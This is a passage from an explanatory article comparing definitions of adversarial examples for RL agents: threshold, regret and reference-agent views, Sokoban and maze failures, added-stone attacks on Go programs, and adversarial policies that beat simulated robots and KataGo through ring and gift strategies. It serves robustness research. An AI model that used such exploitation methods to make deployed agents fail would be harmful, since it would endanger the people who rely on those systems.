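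They also built a zig-zag level that they could make any size. The puzzle is simple, but the path from the box to the target gets longer as the board grows. The network solved every zig-zag up to 15 × 15 and failed on every one from 16 × 16 upwards. Extra thinking time, in which the network processes the same picture repeatedly before it moves, didn't help.

The follow-up paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) calls levels like these "simple and natural adversarial examples". The phrase fits the threshold view well because the network doesn't finish the 16 × 16 zig-zag, even though nobody has tampered with anything and the level isn't meant to resemble a clean one.

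The follow-up also offers an explanation. The network stores its plan as a trail of activity on an internal map of the board, with one set of signals for each direction it could push a box. The trail grows square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two ends meet. On large boards the signals fade as the trail gets longer, so the ends never meet. This is understandable, since the network trained only on small boards, where boxes and targets are never far apart.

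To test the explanation, the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the trail by 1.2. The altered network solved zig-zags up to 25 × 25, but the signals faded again on much larger boards, and larger multipliers could make the network get stuck on a wrong path. Few studies of failing agents identify the cause of the failure, let alone partially fix it.

The original network's output layer fits only a 10 × 10 board, so for larger boards the researchers replaced it with a much simpler one, which chooses the same move as the original 77.9% of the time. The agent that fails at size 16 is therefore not quite the same one that solved 99.3% of the ordinary levels. The replacement is probably not the main cause of the failures, since strengthening weights in a different part of the network raised the limit from 15 to 25. But p(x) always describes a complete agent, including any changes made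 to run the test.

Whether a level is adversarial can also depend on how long the network thinks before it moves. On the harder 10 × 10 levels, six extra thinking steps at the start raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. Without them, it sometimes pushed the first box into place too early and blocked the rest of the level.

The criterion for success in an episode also matters. Taufeeque and colleagues allowed 120 moves on ordinary levels and 1,000 on large ones. If they had kept the limit at 120 for large levels, even a perfect player would have run out of moves on a big enough zig-zag, and they would have learned nothing about the network from the test.

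### Why τ hardly matters when outcomes are certain

The rules of Sokoban involve no chance. If the network also always makes the move it rates highest, every attempt at a level goes the same way, and p(x) is either 0 or 1. Any τ above 0, whether 0.01 or 0.99, then gives the same list of adversarial levels, those where p(x) is 0, and a tester only needs to run each level once. The results still depend on the success criterion and the range of levels included.

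The threshold matters when p(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, which depends partly on how the tester describes a situation. Suppose a maze has ten possible starting positions, and an agent always succeeds from six of them and always fails from the other four. If x is the layout alone, with the starting position chosen at random, then p(x) = 0.6, so the maze is not adversarial at τ = 0.5. If x includes the starting position, there are ten situations instead of one, and four of them are adversarial at any τ above 0.

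The driving test by Hamdi and colleagues has the same feature. Each situation is a camera position and a type of weather, and the score is an average over five routes. A car that completes four of the five routes passes, even if it would crash on the fifth every time. Including the route in the description of the situation would expose this failure. The less detailed description is still natural for someone who wants to know whether a new camera mounting is acceptable overall.

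When a study reports a success rate of 60%, the failures may come from real randomness in the agent or its surroundings, or from something the tester could have held fixed but left to vary.

Even with real randomness, the exact value of τ makes little difference if p(x) is close to 0 or 1 in most situations. The chart of maze failures suggests a pattern like this, with many easy mazes and a few where the agent nearly always fails. Those few are adversarial under any threshold that a tester is likely to pick.

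### The case for counting missed goals

The main argument for this definition is that it measures whether the agent is likely to reach its goal, which is what its users want to know. Someone who sends a robot to fetch a parcel cares whether the parcel arrives. They probably don't mind if the robot turns left where it would normally turn right, and they may not mind a slightly lower return. But an attack that hardly changes the average return might cause an occasional disaster, and a threshold on p(x) can detect such an attack if τ is high enough.

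This view also treats natural failures and deliberate attacks alike. A car with a badly mounted camera is just as likely to crash whether a saboteur or a careless mechanic mounted it. Kohli and colleagues compare the problem to debugging software, where a bug is any behaviour that departs from the specification, whatever triggers it. For an agent, the specification could be that p(x) is at least τ in every situation in scope. An adversarial example is then a situation where the agent violates this specification, and a developer can try to fix it without imagining an attacker.

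Another advantage is that a probability means the same thing for every type of change. A tilted camera, a sharper bend in a race course and six more rows on a Sokoban board have no obvious common measure of size, but with a shared success criterion, a tester can compare how often the agent fails in each case. Such comparisons are harder under the observation view because its budgets don't carry over even from one robot to another.

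The definition's weakness is that it counts every failure, including unsurprising ones. Besides the zig-zags, Taufeeque and colleagues tried their network on a public collection of Sokoban levels. It solved 64 of the 484 levels that were longer than 10 squares in both directions. If its play is deterministic, the other 420 are all adversarial examples, just like the 16 × 16 zig-zag. Yet we learn much less about a network when it fails at a large, difficult puzzle than when it fails at a large, easy one. The zig-zag is interesting because it is so simple, and p(x) does not measure simplicity.

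The drone results leave a similar doubt, because Hamdi and colleagues compare the drone's score with a fixed threshold rather than with another pilot's score. Any drone flying at speed might fail on a course with very sharp turns or with gates very close together. At the extreme, a maze whose goal is walled off has p(x) = 0 for every agent, so it is an adversarial example for all of them at any τ above 0.

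## The view that failure counts only where a better agent would succeed

If a maze has no route to the goal, an agent's failure there does not reveal a flaw that its developers could fix. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy*, object to tests that simply look for failures because an agent is not to blame for a failure it could not have avoided. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, give less artificial examples. Traffic can leave a car no way to avoid a crash, and a two-legged robot can be in a position where nothing could keep it upright.

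The alternative is to put a second agent, the *reference agent*, in the same situation and compare the two. If p_ref(x) is the reference agent's goal-reaching probability, x is adversarial for the tested agent when

p_ref(x) − p(x) ≥ δ

where δ is a margin between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. The left-hand side is the tested agent's *regret*, measured here as a difference in the chance of success. The reference agent may be optimal, so that no agent has a better chance from x, or it may just be stronger than the agent under test.

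### Four mazes under two definitions

Suppose a tester compares a threshold of τ = 0.5 with a margin of δ = 0.3.

| Maze | Tested agent, p(x) | Reference agent, p_ref(x) | Adversarial if p(x) < 0.5? | Adversarial if the gap is at least 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Very hard | 0.35 | 0.45 | Yes | No |
| Very easy | 0.65 | 1 | No | Yes |

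The relative definition excludes the impossible maze and the very hard one, but it is stricter about the very easy maze, where the tested agent fails 35% of the time and the reference agent never fails.

If the reference agent always succeeds, p_ref(x) is 1 and the condition becomes p(x) ≤ 1 − δ. With δ = 0.3, that is an absolute threshold of 0.7. The choice between an absolute and a relative definition therefore matters only when the reference agent sometimes fails.

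How common those situations are depends on the task. Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural networks on standard planning puzzles, using random moves to generate starting states. Whenever a network missed the goal, they checked whether a solution existed. In six of the puzzles, the player can undo the effects of any action, so every state has a solution and every failure was avoidable. Floortile and Matching Blocksworld have dead ends, and only 4.6% and 1.1% of the failures there were avoidable, so a plain count of failures would have consisted almost entirely of cases that no agent could have solved.

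Eniser and colleagues similarly found that at least half of the failures they checked in LunarLander were unavoidable. In both studies, random moves may have put the agent in hopeless positions that it would rarely reach by itself, so the share of unavoidable failures is probably lower in normal use.

### What counts as doing better

Neither Steinmetz et al. nor Eniser et al. use a margin. They call a state a *bug* if any other policy would do better from it, however slightly. This works well for puzzles without chance, where the size of δ matters no more than that of τ. Where chance plays a part, a state from which the agent succeeds 98% of the time is a bug if another policy would succeed 99% of the time, and most testers wouldn't want such small differences reported.

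These definitions judge the whole run from a state, not the next action. Steinmetz and colleagues give an example with two states, each of which has one action that leads to the goal and another that leads to the other state. Moving to the other state is never a mistake by itself, because the agent can still reach the goal from there. But a policy that does this in both states goes back and forth forever, and even a perfect table of acceptable actions would not reveal this fault.

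The comparison also has to account for luck. Suppose an agent chooses a door that is safe nine times in ten over one that is safe one time in ten, but fails anyway. If the tester replays the episode with the same random numbers, an agent that picks the worse door may survive, even though the first agent made the right choice. Eniser and colleagues call a failure a *seed-bug* if another policy would have avoided it under the same random numbers. They use seed-bugs as a substitute for real bugs because checking for one takes far fewer runs than estimating a probability. In LunarLander, 98% of the seed-bugs that their basic test reported were also real bugs.

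### Meaningless stones on a Go board

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a reference agent to define adversarial examples in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. The programs attacked in the paper combine a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates the current player's chance of winning and a probability for each possible move. The search uses these estimates to look ahead, one *simulation* at a time. More simulations make the program stronger but slower.

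No table gives the right move for every Go position, so Lan and colleagues appoint an *examiner*: KataGo, the strongest of their four programs, running 800 simulations per position. The attack on a program's choice of move, which they call a *policy attack*, goes as follows:

1. Take a position from a recorded game, and ask the examiner for the current player's chance of winning.
2. Check that the tested program plays a reasonable move, one that costs no more than 0.15 of that chance.
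3. Add one stone, or one black and one white, inside territory that one player already controls. The same player is still to move.
4. Check that each added stone is "meaningless", meaning that it changes the examiner's estimate by at most 0.1, and that the estimate for the final position is also within 0.1 of the original.
5. Ask the tested program for a move in the altered position. The attack succeeds if the move costs at least 0.5 of the chance of winning, again according to the examiner.

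For example, the examiner might give Black a 0.90 chance of winning in the original position and 0.88 after the program's move. With two extra stones the estimate is 0.86, so the two positions count as equivalent. If the program now plays a move that leaves Black with 0.25, it has lowered Black's chance by 0.61, which is wrong under a threshold of 0.5 but not under one of 0.7. Lan and colleagues also require that the program's original move still be good in the altered position and that its new move be bad in the original one, which lets a person compare the two moves directly.

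The *value attack* targets the network's estimate of who is winning. The estimate has to be within 0.15 of the examiner's before the change and at least 0.5 away from it afterwards. A program with a bad estimate may still choose a good move, so the policy attack is closer to the relative definition, and its threshold for a wrong move plays the role of δ. But it measures the regret from one move, not the program's chance of winning if it plays the rest of the game by itself.

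The policy attack skips positions that the current player is already losing, because those positions have no correct answer to attack. If a player has a 0.4 chance of winning, no move can lower it by 0.5. One-sided games were harder to attack in general. In 20 games between a strong program and a much weaker one limited to 5 simulations, adding one stone never led to a move bad enough to meet a threshold of 0.7. Lan and colleagues suggest that when one side is far ahead, it is hard for a program to play badly enough to lose.

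### How the Go results vary with the thresholds

Lan and colleagues varied the threshold for counting an answer as wrong. The table shows the share of games in which they could fool KataGo's network, running without search, by adding one or two stones.

| Attack | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (bad move) | 92% | 82% | 48% |
| Value (bad estimate) | 100% | 94% | 62% |

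The network is weak even at a strict threshold. At 0.9, the program has to turn an almost certain win into an almost certain loss, and it does so in nearly half of the games. But an attack counts as successful if it finds one such position anywhere in a game, and each game has about 600,000 altered positions on average, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often the network would go wrong if somebody added stones at random.

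The other two thresholds have less support. Lan and colleagues tried several values for "equivalent" and "correct" and chose 0.1 and 0.15 because the resulting examples were easier for people to understand. They don't report success rates for the values they rejected.

More search makes KataGo harder to mislead. Lan and colleagues tested this on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, with a threshold of 0.5. When KataGo used 25 simulations, attacks could make it play a bad move in every game. With 50, the policy attack worked in 68% of games and the value attack in 58%. Their abstract says KataGo plays a losing move in 58% of games, but the detailed results give that figure for the value attack only. They point out that some programs are superhuman with 50 simulations, though the fall from 100% to 68% suggests that a longer search would remove many of the remaining errors.

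Three amateur players then checked 100 of the examples. In 90% of cases they quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless, and after more thought and discussion they agreed about the rest. In the abstract, the 90% figure refers to the program's mistakes instead. The players judged the moves separately, and for this they also saw the program's original move. They recognised every mistake by a network without search, but only 70% of the mistakes by programs with search. For the other 30%, the only evidence that the move is bad comes from the examiner.

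Lan and colleagues trace many of the bad moves to the networks' heavy reliance on the most recent move, which in an altered game is often one of the meaningless stones. When they averaged the network's output over two orderings of the same moves, the success rate of the one-stone policy attack on the 19 games fell from 84% to 58%. Part of the problem therefore comes from the unusual move history rather than the board position.

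They also tried NoGo, a related game with no human experts. To confirm the agent's mistakes, they used an old-fashioned search program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the agent. In half of the 20 games they attacked, the agent made a serious mistake that this much weaker program could recognise. A reference agent therefore needs to be better only in the situation in question, not overall.

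### Testing an agent on an easier case

Software testers have a similar problem when they don't know a program's correct output. They can run the program on two related inputs and check whether the results are consistent. Eniser and colleagues apply this to agents by comparing how an agent does in a situation and in an easier version of it. If the agent does worse in the easier version, it has a bug there.

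One experiment used a simulated car that has to reach the end of a two-lane highway. Suppose the car succeeds 90% of the time on a busy stretch of road, but only 70% of the time after the tester removes one of the vehicles ahead. On the emptier road, an agent could make the same decisions that worked on the busy one, as if the missing vehicle were still there, and succeed at least 90% of the time. So the best possible agent has p_ref ≥ 0.9 on the emptier road, and the tested agent's regret is at least 0.2. The tester doesn't need to find a better agent to know this, because the tested agent's success rate on the busy road serves as the reference.

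For each highway state, Eniser and colleagues generated up to 500 harder versions by adding a vehicle at a safe distance. They estimated every failure probability from 50 runs. The test found an average of 553 bugs, compared with 589 for a perfect method that they could compute only for this task.

Some of these bugs could be due to chance. Two sets of 50 runs often differ slightly even when the true probabilities are the same, and the test stops as soon as one of the 500 harder versions looks better. A margin δ would make such false alarms less likely. A later version of the test, in Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, compares rewards and counts a bug only if the agent scores worse on the easier version in every pair of runs. In the same paper, using the bugs as extra starting points for training clearly reduced the number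 of bugs in two of six tasks, slightly reduced it in two more, and had mixed results in the other two.

Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) use *Gimitest*, a software tool for testing agents, to apply the idea to cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. They made the task easier by starting the pole closer to vertical, and counted a bug whenever the agent could balance the pole from the original angle but not from the smaller one. They found more than 100 bugs, typically where the starting angle or position was large or negative. The total depends on how many starts they tried, so it doesn't show how often the agent fails. But each case is hard to excuse, because an agent that can recover from a larger tilt should also be able to recover from a smaller one.

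*Gimitest* also includes a test that doesn't check whether a failure was avoidable. In Lunar Lander, Gross and colleagues varied the initial push on the spacecraft and counted every crash or disappearance from view as a failure. Random testing showed that the agent was especially unsafe when the push was downwards and to the right. This finding is useful, but some of these pushes may have been too strong for any pilot to recover from.

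An agent that drops the pole every time passes the easier-case test, because it never solves the harder case. Gross and colleagues note that such consistency is necessary for correct behaviour but not sufficient. The tester must also know which version is easier. The tester can safely assume that removing a vehicle from a road makes driving easier, but a smaller tilt may not make balancing easier if the pole is already rotating quickly in the wrong direction.

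### Building mazes that maximise regret

Regret is also useful for generating training situations for an agent. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem with the obvious method, which is to reward a network for designing mazes in which the agent does badly. The network soon learns to wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from a maze it cannot solve.

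The PAIRED method adds a second agent. The designer's reward is the second agent's return minus the first agent's return in the same maze. If the goal is unreachable, both agents fail and the designer gets no reward, so it has to look for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't. As the first agent improves, simple mazes no longer produce a reward, and the designer has to build more complex ones. Agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes or on mazes designed to minimise their return.

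Dennis and colleagues prove that an agent that minimises its worst regret will succeed wherever success is possible, provided that some agent can do this and that the returns for success and failure are clearly separated. Suppose an agent always earns between 90 and 100 for solving a maze, and between 0 and 10 for failing. An agent that succeeds in every solvable maze never has a regret above 10, because it can lose at most 10 by succeeding slowly or failing badly. An agent that fails in one solvable maze earns at most 10 where it could have earned at least 90, so its regret there is at least 80. Minimising the worst regret therefore rules that agent out. Maximising the worst return need not rule it out, because in an unsolvable maze a competent agent may score no better than an incompetent one.

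PAIRED measures regret in returns rather than probabilities, so when rewards are discounted, an agent that never fails can still have positive regret because it is slow. A tester who cares only about missed goals would have to ignore that regret.

The designer's estimate of regret also favors the second agent, because PAIRED compares that agent's best result over several attempts at a maze with the first agent's average. If the two agents are identical and each succeeds half the time, the best of four attempts is a success with probability 0.94, so the estimated regret averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44 when it should be zero. The comparison is reasonable in a maze without chance events, because one success proves that some agent could succeed every time. If the floor is randomly slippery, the one success may just have been luck. The estimate makes sense as a training signal but would be a poor way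 to decide whether a particular maze is adversarial.

### When there is no good reference agent

The relative definition depends on the quality of the reference agent, and often nobody has a suitable one. According to *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as finding an optimal plan. The paper avoids this problem by automatically generating easier cases. Steinmetz and colleagues note that people train agents mainly for tasks where planning is infeasible, so the tasks that most need testing tend to lack a reference.

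Steinmetz and colleagues prove that optimistic estimates of what is possible don't help to confirm a bug. For example, a tester who ignores the walls of a maze can calculate that the goal is at least ten steps away, but this doesn't show that any agent can get there. A tester using such bounds can confirm a bug only by finding a better solution than the agent's own.

Sometimes the tested agent can itself provide the solution that shows a failure was avoidable. In one test, Steinmetz and colleagues tried every alternative for the first one or two actions, then handed control back to the same agent. If it then reached the goal, the original failure was avoidable. This test confirmed 98% of the avoidable failures in the puzzle Transport but only 20% in VisitAll.

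When a reference agent exists, running it can take a lot of computation. The policy attack on KataGo with 50 simulations ran the examiner an average of 41,702 times per game. At 800 simulations each, that is about 33 million simulations. It would have taken far more without a shortcut, which is easiest to explain for the value attack. The examiner's estimates for the original and altered positions may differ by at most 0.1, and the tested network's estimate for the altered position must be wrong by at least 0.5. The network's estimate must therefore be at least 0.4 away from the examiner's estimate for the *original* position, which the attacker already has. Checking this first eliminates more than 99% of the candidates before the attacker has to run the examiner on them.

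A reference agent can also fail in the same situations as the agent under test. The examiner in the Go study uses KataGo's network, so stones that cause errors in KataGo may cause them in the examiner too. Lan and colleagues reduce this risk by making the examiner consider the move it rated best in the original position. This hint requires an original position, so there is no equivalent for a maze that a search program builds from scratch.

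In the maze study by Ruderman and colleagues, different agents tended to fail in the same places. Suppose the tested agent reaches the goal 5% of the time in one of these simple mazes and the reference agent reaches it 10% of the time. The regret is only 0.05, so the maze is not adversarial at δ = 0.3, even though a person might walk straight to the goal. The regret criterion therefore misses a weakness that both agents share, while a plain threshold on p(x) would detect it.

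A program that plans its route from a map would find the goal every time. If the agent sees only the corridor ahead, it may do worse than the program because it has no map rather than because it is flawed. A person with the same first-person view would be a fairer comparison, but could not work through the thousands of mazes that a search may generate.

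## The view that an adversarial example can be an opponent's strategy

On the fourth view, the adversarial example is an opponent's entire strategy, trained to make one particular agent lose. Unlike a maze, an opponent responds to what the agent does. Researchers call this kind of strategy an *adversarial policy* and the agent under attack the *victim*.

The attacker may make only the moves the rules allow. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is more realistic than giving the attacker control of the victim's observations. A pedestrian can walk into a self-driving car's view, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

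The usual measure is the attacker's win rate against a victim with a fixed policy. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can train by ordinary reinforcement learning, as the learned observation attackers did. The opponent's policy becomes part of the situation x, and if every game ends in a win or a loss, the attacker's win rate is the victim's failure probability, 1 − p(x).

### Exploitability and equilibrium

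In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every game to one who always chooses paper. A player who picks each option at random with probability 1/3 will on average win a third of the games, lose a third and draw a third, whatever the opponent does. When both players do this, neither can gain by switching strategy, so their pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*.

A policy's *exploitability* is how much better the best possible opponent does against it than against perfect play. In a game without draws where players alternate sides, no opponent can expect to win more than 50% of games against perfect play. If an opponent wins 97% of its games against a policy, that policy's exploitability is therefore at least 47 percentage points, and more if a better opponent exists.

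The equilibrium can also serve as a threshold. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), people and language models played repeated rock-paper-scissors against bots that adapted to them. Against the two hardest bots, people and the model GPT OSS 120B won less often than equilibrium play would have, so the bots were exploiting them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 did slightly better than equilibrium play.

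For a game as complex as Go, a win rate above 50% is weaker evidence of a particular flaw, because a program that was simply better at Go would also win more than half its games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out that any Go program must have weak spots, since perfect play is infeasible.

The measure is also best suited to games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues avoid cooperative tasks such as driving because even the best possible driver may be unable to prevent harm caused by another driver.

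### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots in four games: a penalty shootout, a race past a blocker, and sumo wrestling with two-legged or four-legged bodies. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps by *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing against versions of itself. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many, and received a reward only at the end of a game. The researchers trained five adversaries against each victim and tested the best one in 1,000 games.

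In the race, called You Shall Not Pass, the runner has to reach a finish line and the blocker has to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stands up but collapses into a contorted position, and the runner usually falls over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a constant, typical starting position.

| Blocker | Win rate against the normal runner | Win rate against the runner that can't see it |
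|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner does worse when it can't see a normal blocker, but it becomes almost unbeatable when it can't see the adversary. The adversary therefore wins through what the runner observes. Those observations are all accurate, so the observation view would exclude this attack.

A limp robot and a randomly moving one won less than 1% of the time in this game and in sumo, so unusual behaviour alone does not explain the result. In the shootout, they won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, so an adversary's win rate there is less impressive.

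Results in two-legged sumo were mixed. The adversary loses at once if it falls over, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The researchers had also changed the rules so that a wrestler who falls before any contact loses, whereas the original game counts this as a draw. An opponent that makes the victim fall without touching it can win only under the new rule.

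Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries, which won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

### Measuring success with a yes or no

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, make the link to p(x) explicit. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's training rewards, which may include penalties for things like wasted effort. It instead uses an indicator that equals 1 if the victim succeeds and 0 otherwise. The attacker's objective is the negative of the indicator's expected value, −p(x), and its success rate is 1 − p(x).

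An attacker rewarded only for winning has little to learn from while it loses nearly every game. Zheng and colleagues' method, IMAP, adds a bonus for exploration, such as reaching states unlike those already visited, and reduces the bonus as training goes on. In You Shall Not Pass, the best version of IMAP won 83.91% of games, compared with 59% when Zheng and colleagues ran Gleave and colleagues' earlier method. The original paper had reported 86% for its best adversary, so whether IMAP is an improvement depends on which figure is used as the baseline.

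The IMAP blocker stays on its feet long enough to intercept the runner and knock it over, which is closer to what a good blocker would do. It wins about as often as the robot lying on the floor, but its wins reveal less about any peculiar weakness in the runner.

IMAP can also alter the observations of an agent that has no opponent. On four such tasks, it reduced the performance of agents trained with a leading defence by 34% to 54%.

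### The first attack on KataGo

The robots were not especially good at their games, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the Go program that Lan and colleagues used as their examiner. Wang and colleagues object to the added-stone attack in the earlier study because anyone who can choose an opponent's moves could make it resign. Their own adversary only places stones or passes on its turn.

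The adversary starts as a random network and plays against fixed versions of KataGo. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training begins against an older, weaker version and moves to a stronger one whenever the adversary wins more than half its games.

KataGo without search plays about as well as a top-100 European player. The first adversary trained with 0.13% of the computation that KataGo had used, and beat it in 1,047 of 1,048 games. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and leaves some weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

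The researchers scored the games under Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go. The adversary gets points for its corner, which contains no enemy stones. KataGo gets none for the empty points in its much larger area, because the adversary's stones are still there. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but one more pass would make it lose by 86.

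### A dispute over who won

Two people in the same position would normally agree that the adversary's scattered stones were dead, remove them and award the game to KataGo's side. If they disagreed, they could play on until it was clear whether the stones were dead. Several Go players made this objection in *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, a LessWrong forum discussion. One argued that KataGo had passed because it correctly evaluated its position as winning and had nothing to gain by playing on.

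Some critics also thought that KataGo had trained under different rules from the ones used to score the attack. Its training rules remove some hopeless stones automatically, but only where no sequence of enemy moves could capture the surrounding stones. KataGo's stones in the published games did not meet this condition, so it would have lost under its training rules as well. One critic withdrew the claim after checking this. Wang and colleagues add that KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input, and that they had turned off the options that make it pass in a more human way.

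KataGo's behaviour with search is further evidence that it was making a mistake rather than following human rules. When it searches far enough ahead to evaluate the result of both players passing, it plays on, because passing would lose. With 8 simulations per move, an adversary that modelled KataGo's search exactly still won 88% of games. This fell to 8% with 16 simulations, and the attack stopped working at 32. Some commenters therefore considered the result unimportant, because the network is meant to suggest moves for a search and few people run KataGo with so little search.

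As the dispute shows, whether an adversarial example exists can depend on the episode success criterion. In the sample of 250 games, p(x) was 3/250, or 0.012, under the formal rules. Under ordinary human scoring, KataGo would presumably have won nearly all of them. For any probability threshold between 0.02 and 0.9, the opponent's strategy would then be an adversarial example under the formal rules but not under human scoring, even though the moves were the same.

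The formal rules seem better for testing whether KataGo can do what its developers trained it to do. They are also more practical, because a computer can apply them without the players having to agree about dead stones. KataGo's rules page gives a similar reason for its near-Japanese rules, which bots can use without an outside referee. But someone who wants a practice partner for ordinary Go has little reason to worry about the passing attack.

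### An attack that captures stones

Wang and colleagues next barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained another. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The captured stones leave the board under any rules, so the scoring dispute does not apply to these wins.

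The new adversary also beats the original KataGo, with no restriction on passing:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman with more than 128 simulations. Running 10 million can take more than an hour per move. More search clearly helps, but it does not always prevent losing moves. In five positions where KataGo had made its losing mistake with 1 million simulations, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

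KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that Go programs have trouble evaluating groups of stones that loop around and connect to themselves. Such groups are very rare in normal games, so self-play may provide little training on them.

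People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. *Human games* records six wins in nine games against another program, Leela Zero, which ran 4,096 simulations per move.

### Go programs trained to resist

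*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that from December 2022, Wu started about 0.1% of KataGo's training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The updated program beat the original adversary, but with further training the adversary recovered to a 47% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 simulations.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first was a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the result. The second defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the vulnerability. The table gives the attacker's training computation as a percentage of the defended program's.

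| Defended program | Simulations per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| After nine-round arms race | 512 | New ring variant | 81% | 5% |
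| After nine-round arms race | 4,096 | Ring, final round | 59% | 26% |
| After nine-round arms race | 65,536 | Ring, final round | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It then needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. KataGo trained with this rule and receives a list of forbidden moves. Even without the rule, giving up the stones would not have helped it.

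The last figure in the table is so high because the transformer trained for a fairly short time and its attacker's total includes the training of the original ring adversary, which it started from. The attack still suggests that the earlier network design did not cause the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely explanation. They also cite Wu and colleagues' hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust than a standard network on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

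The defences did make attacks harder. The new ring variant won 81% of games against the arms-race program at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the search setting.

### What win rate counts as a successful attack

A win rate of 50% is a natural threshold, but an exact copy of the victim reaches it without exploiting any weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore also account for computation. They define a victim's robustness at a given win rate as the least computation needed to train an opponent that reaches that rate without using more computation per move than the victim does. At a 50% win rate, this can't exceed the computation needed to train the victim, and it is zero for an attacker who can copy the victim's network.

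Wang and colleagues add a test of whether the opponent is good at the game in general. The adversary should beat the victim, the victim should beat some third player, and the third player should beat the adversary. Their ring adversary passes because it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to amateurs. It ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

This is why a weak opponent's 20% can be more telling than a strong one's 50%. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points below an opponent should win a share of games equal to

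1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

An equally strong opponent should win 50% of its games, and an opponent rated 800 points lower should win about 1%. If the lower-rated opponent wins 20%, the ratings don't account for something about this pair of players. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about their ring adversary, which won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero without being trained against it. They call this significant because even the best human players almost never beat Leela Zero.

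For example, Tseng and colleagues found that the original KataGo beat the arms-race version in 66% of games when both programs used 4,096 simulations. This mainly suggests that the arms race made the program worse at ordinary Go. The final adversary's win rate was lower, at 59%, but it is more worrying because an amateur can defend against the ring attack almost every time.

A plain threshold on p(x) ranks such cases in the opposite order. With τ = 0.7, an equally strong opponent who wins half the games creates an adversarial situation, since p(x) = 0.5, but a novice who wins 20% does not, since p(x) = 0.8. This is reasonable if we care only about how often the agent loses. To find a flaw that training could fix, it is better to ask whether another player would have done better against the same opponent.

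Tseng and colleagues build this comparison into a standard they call *human robustness*. An agent fails if there are moments when a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could take over and consistently get a substantially better result. None of the defended programs met this standard. The person serves as the reference agent and, as in Lan and colleagues' NoGo test, can be a much weaker player overall than the agent being tested.

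## Whether an adversarial change must be small and leave the task solvable

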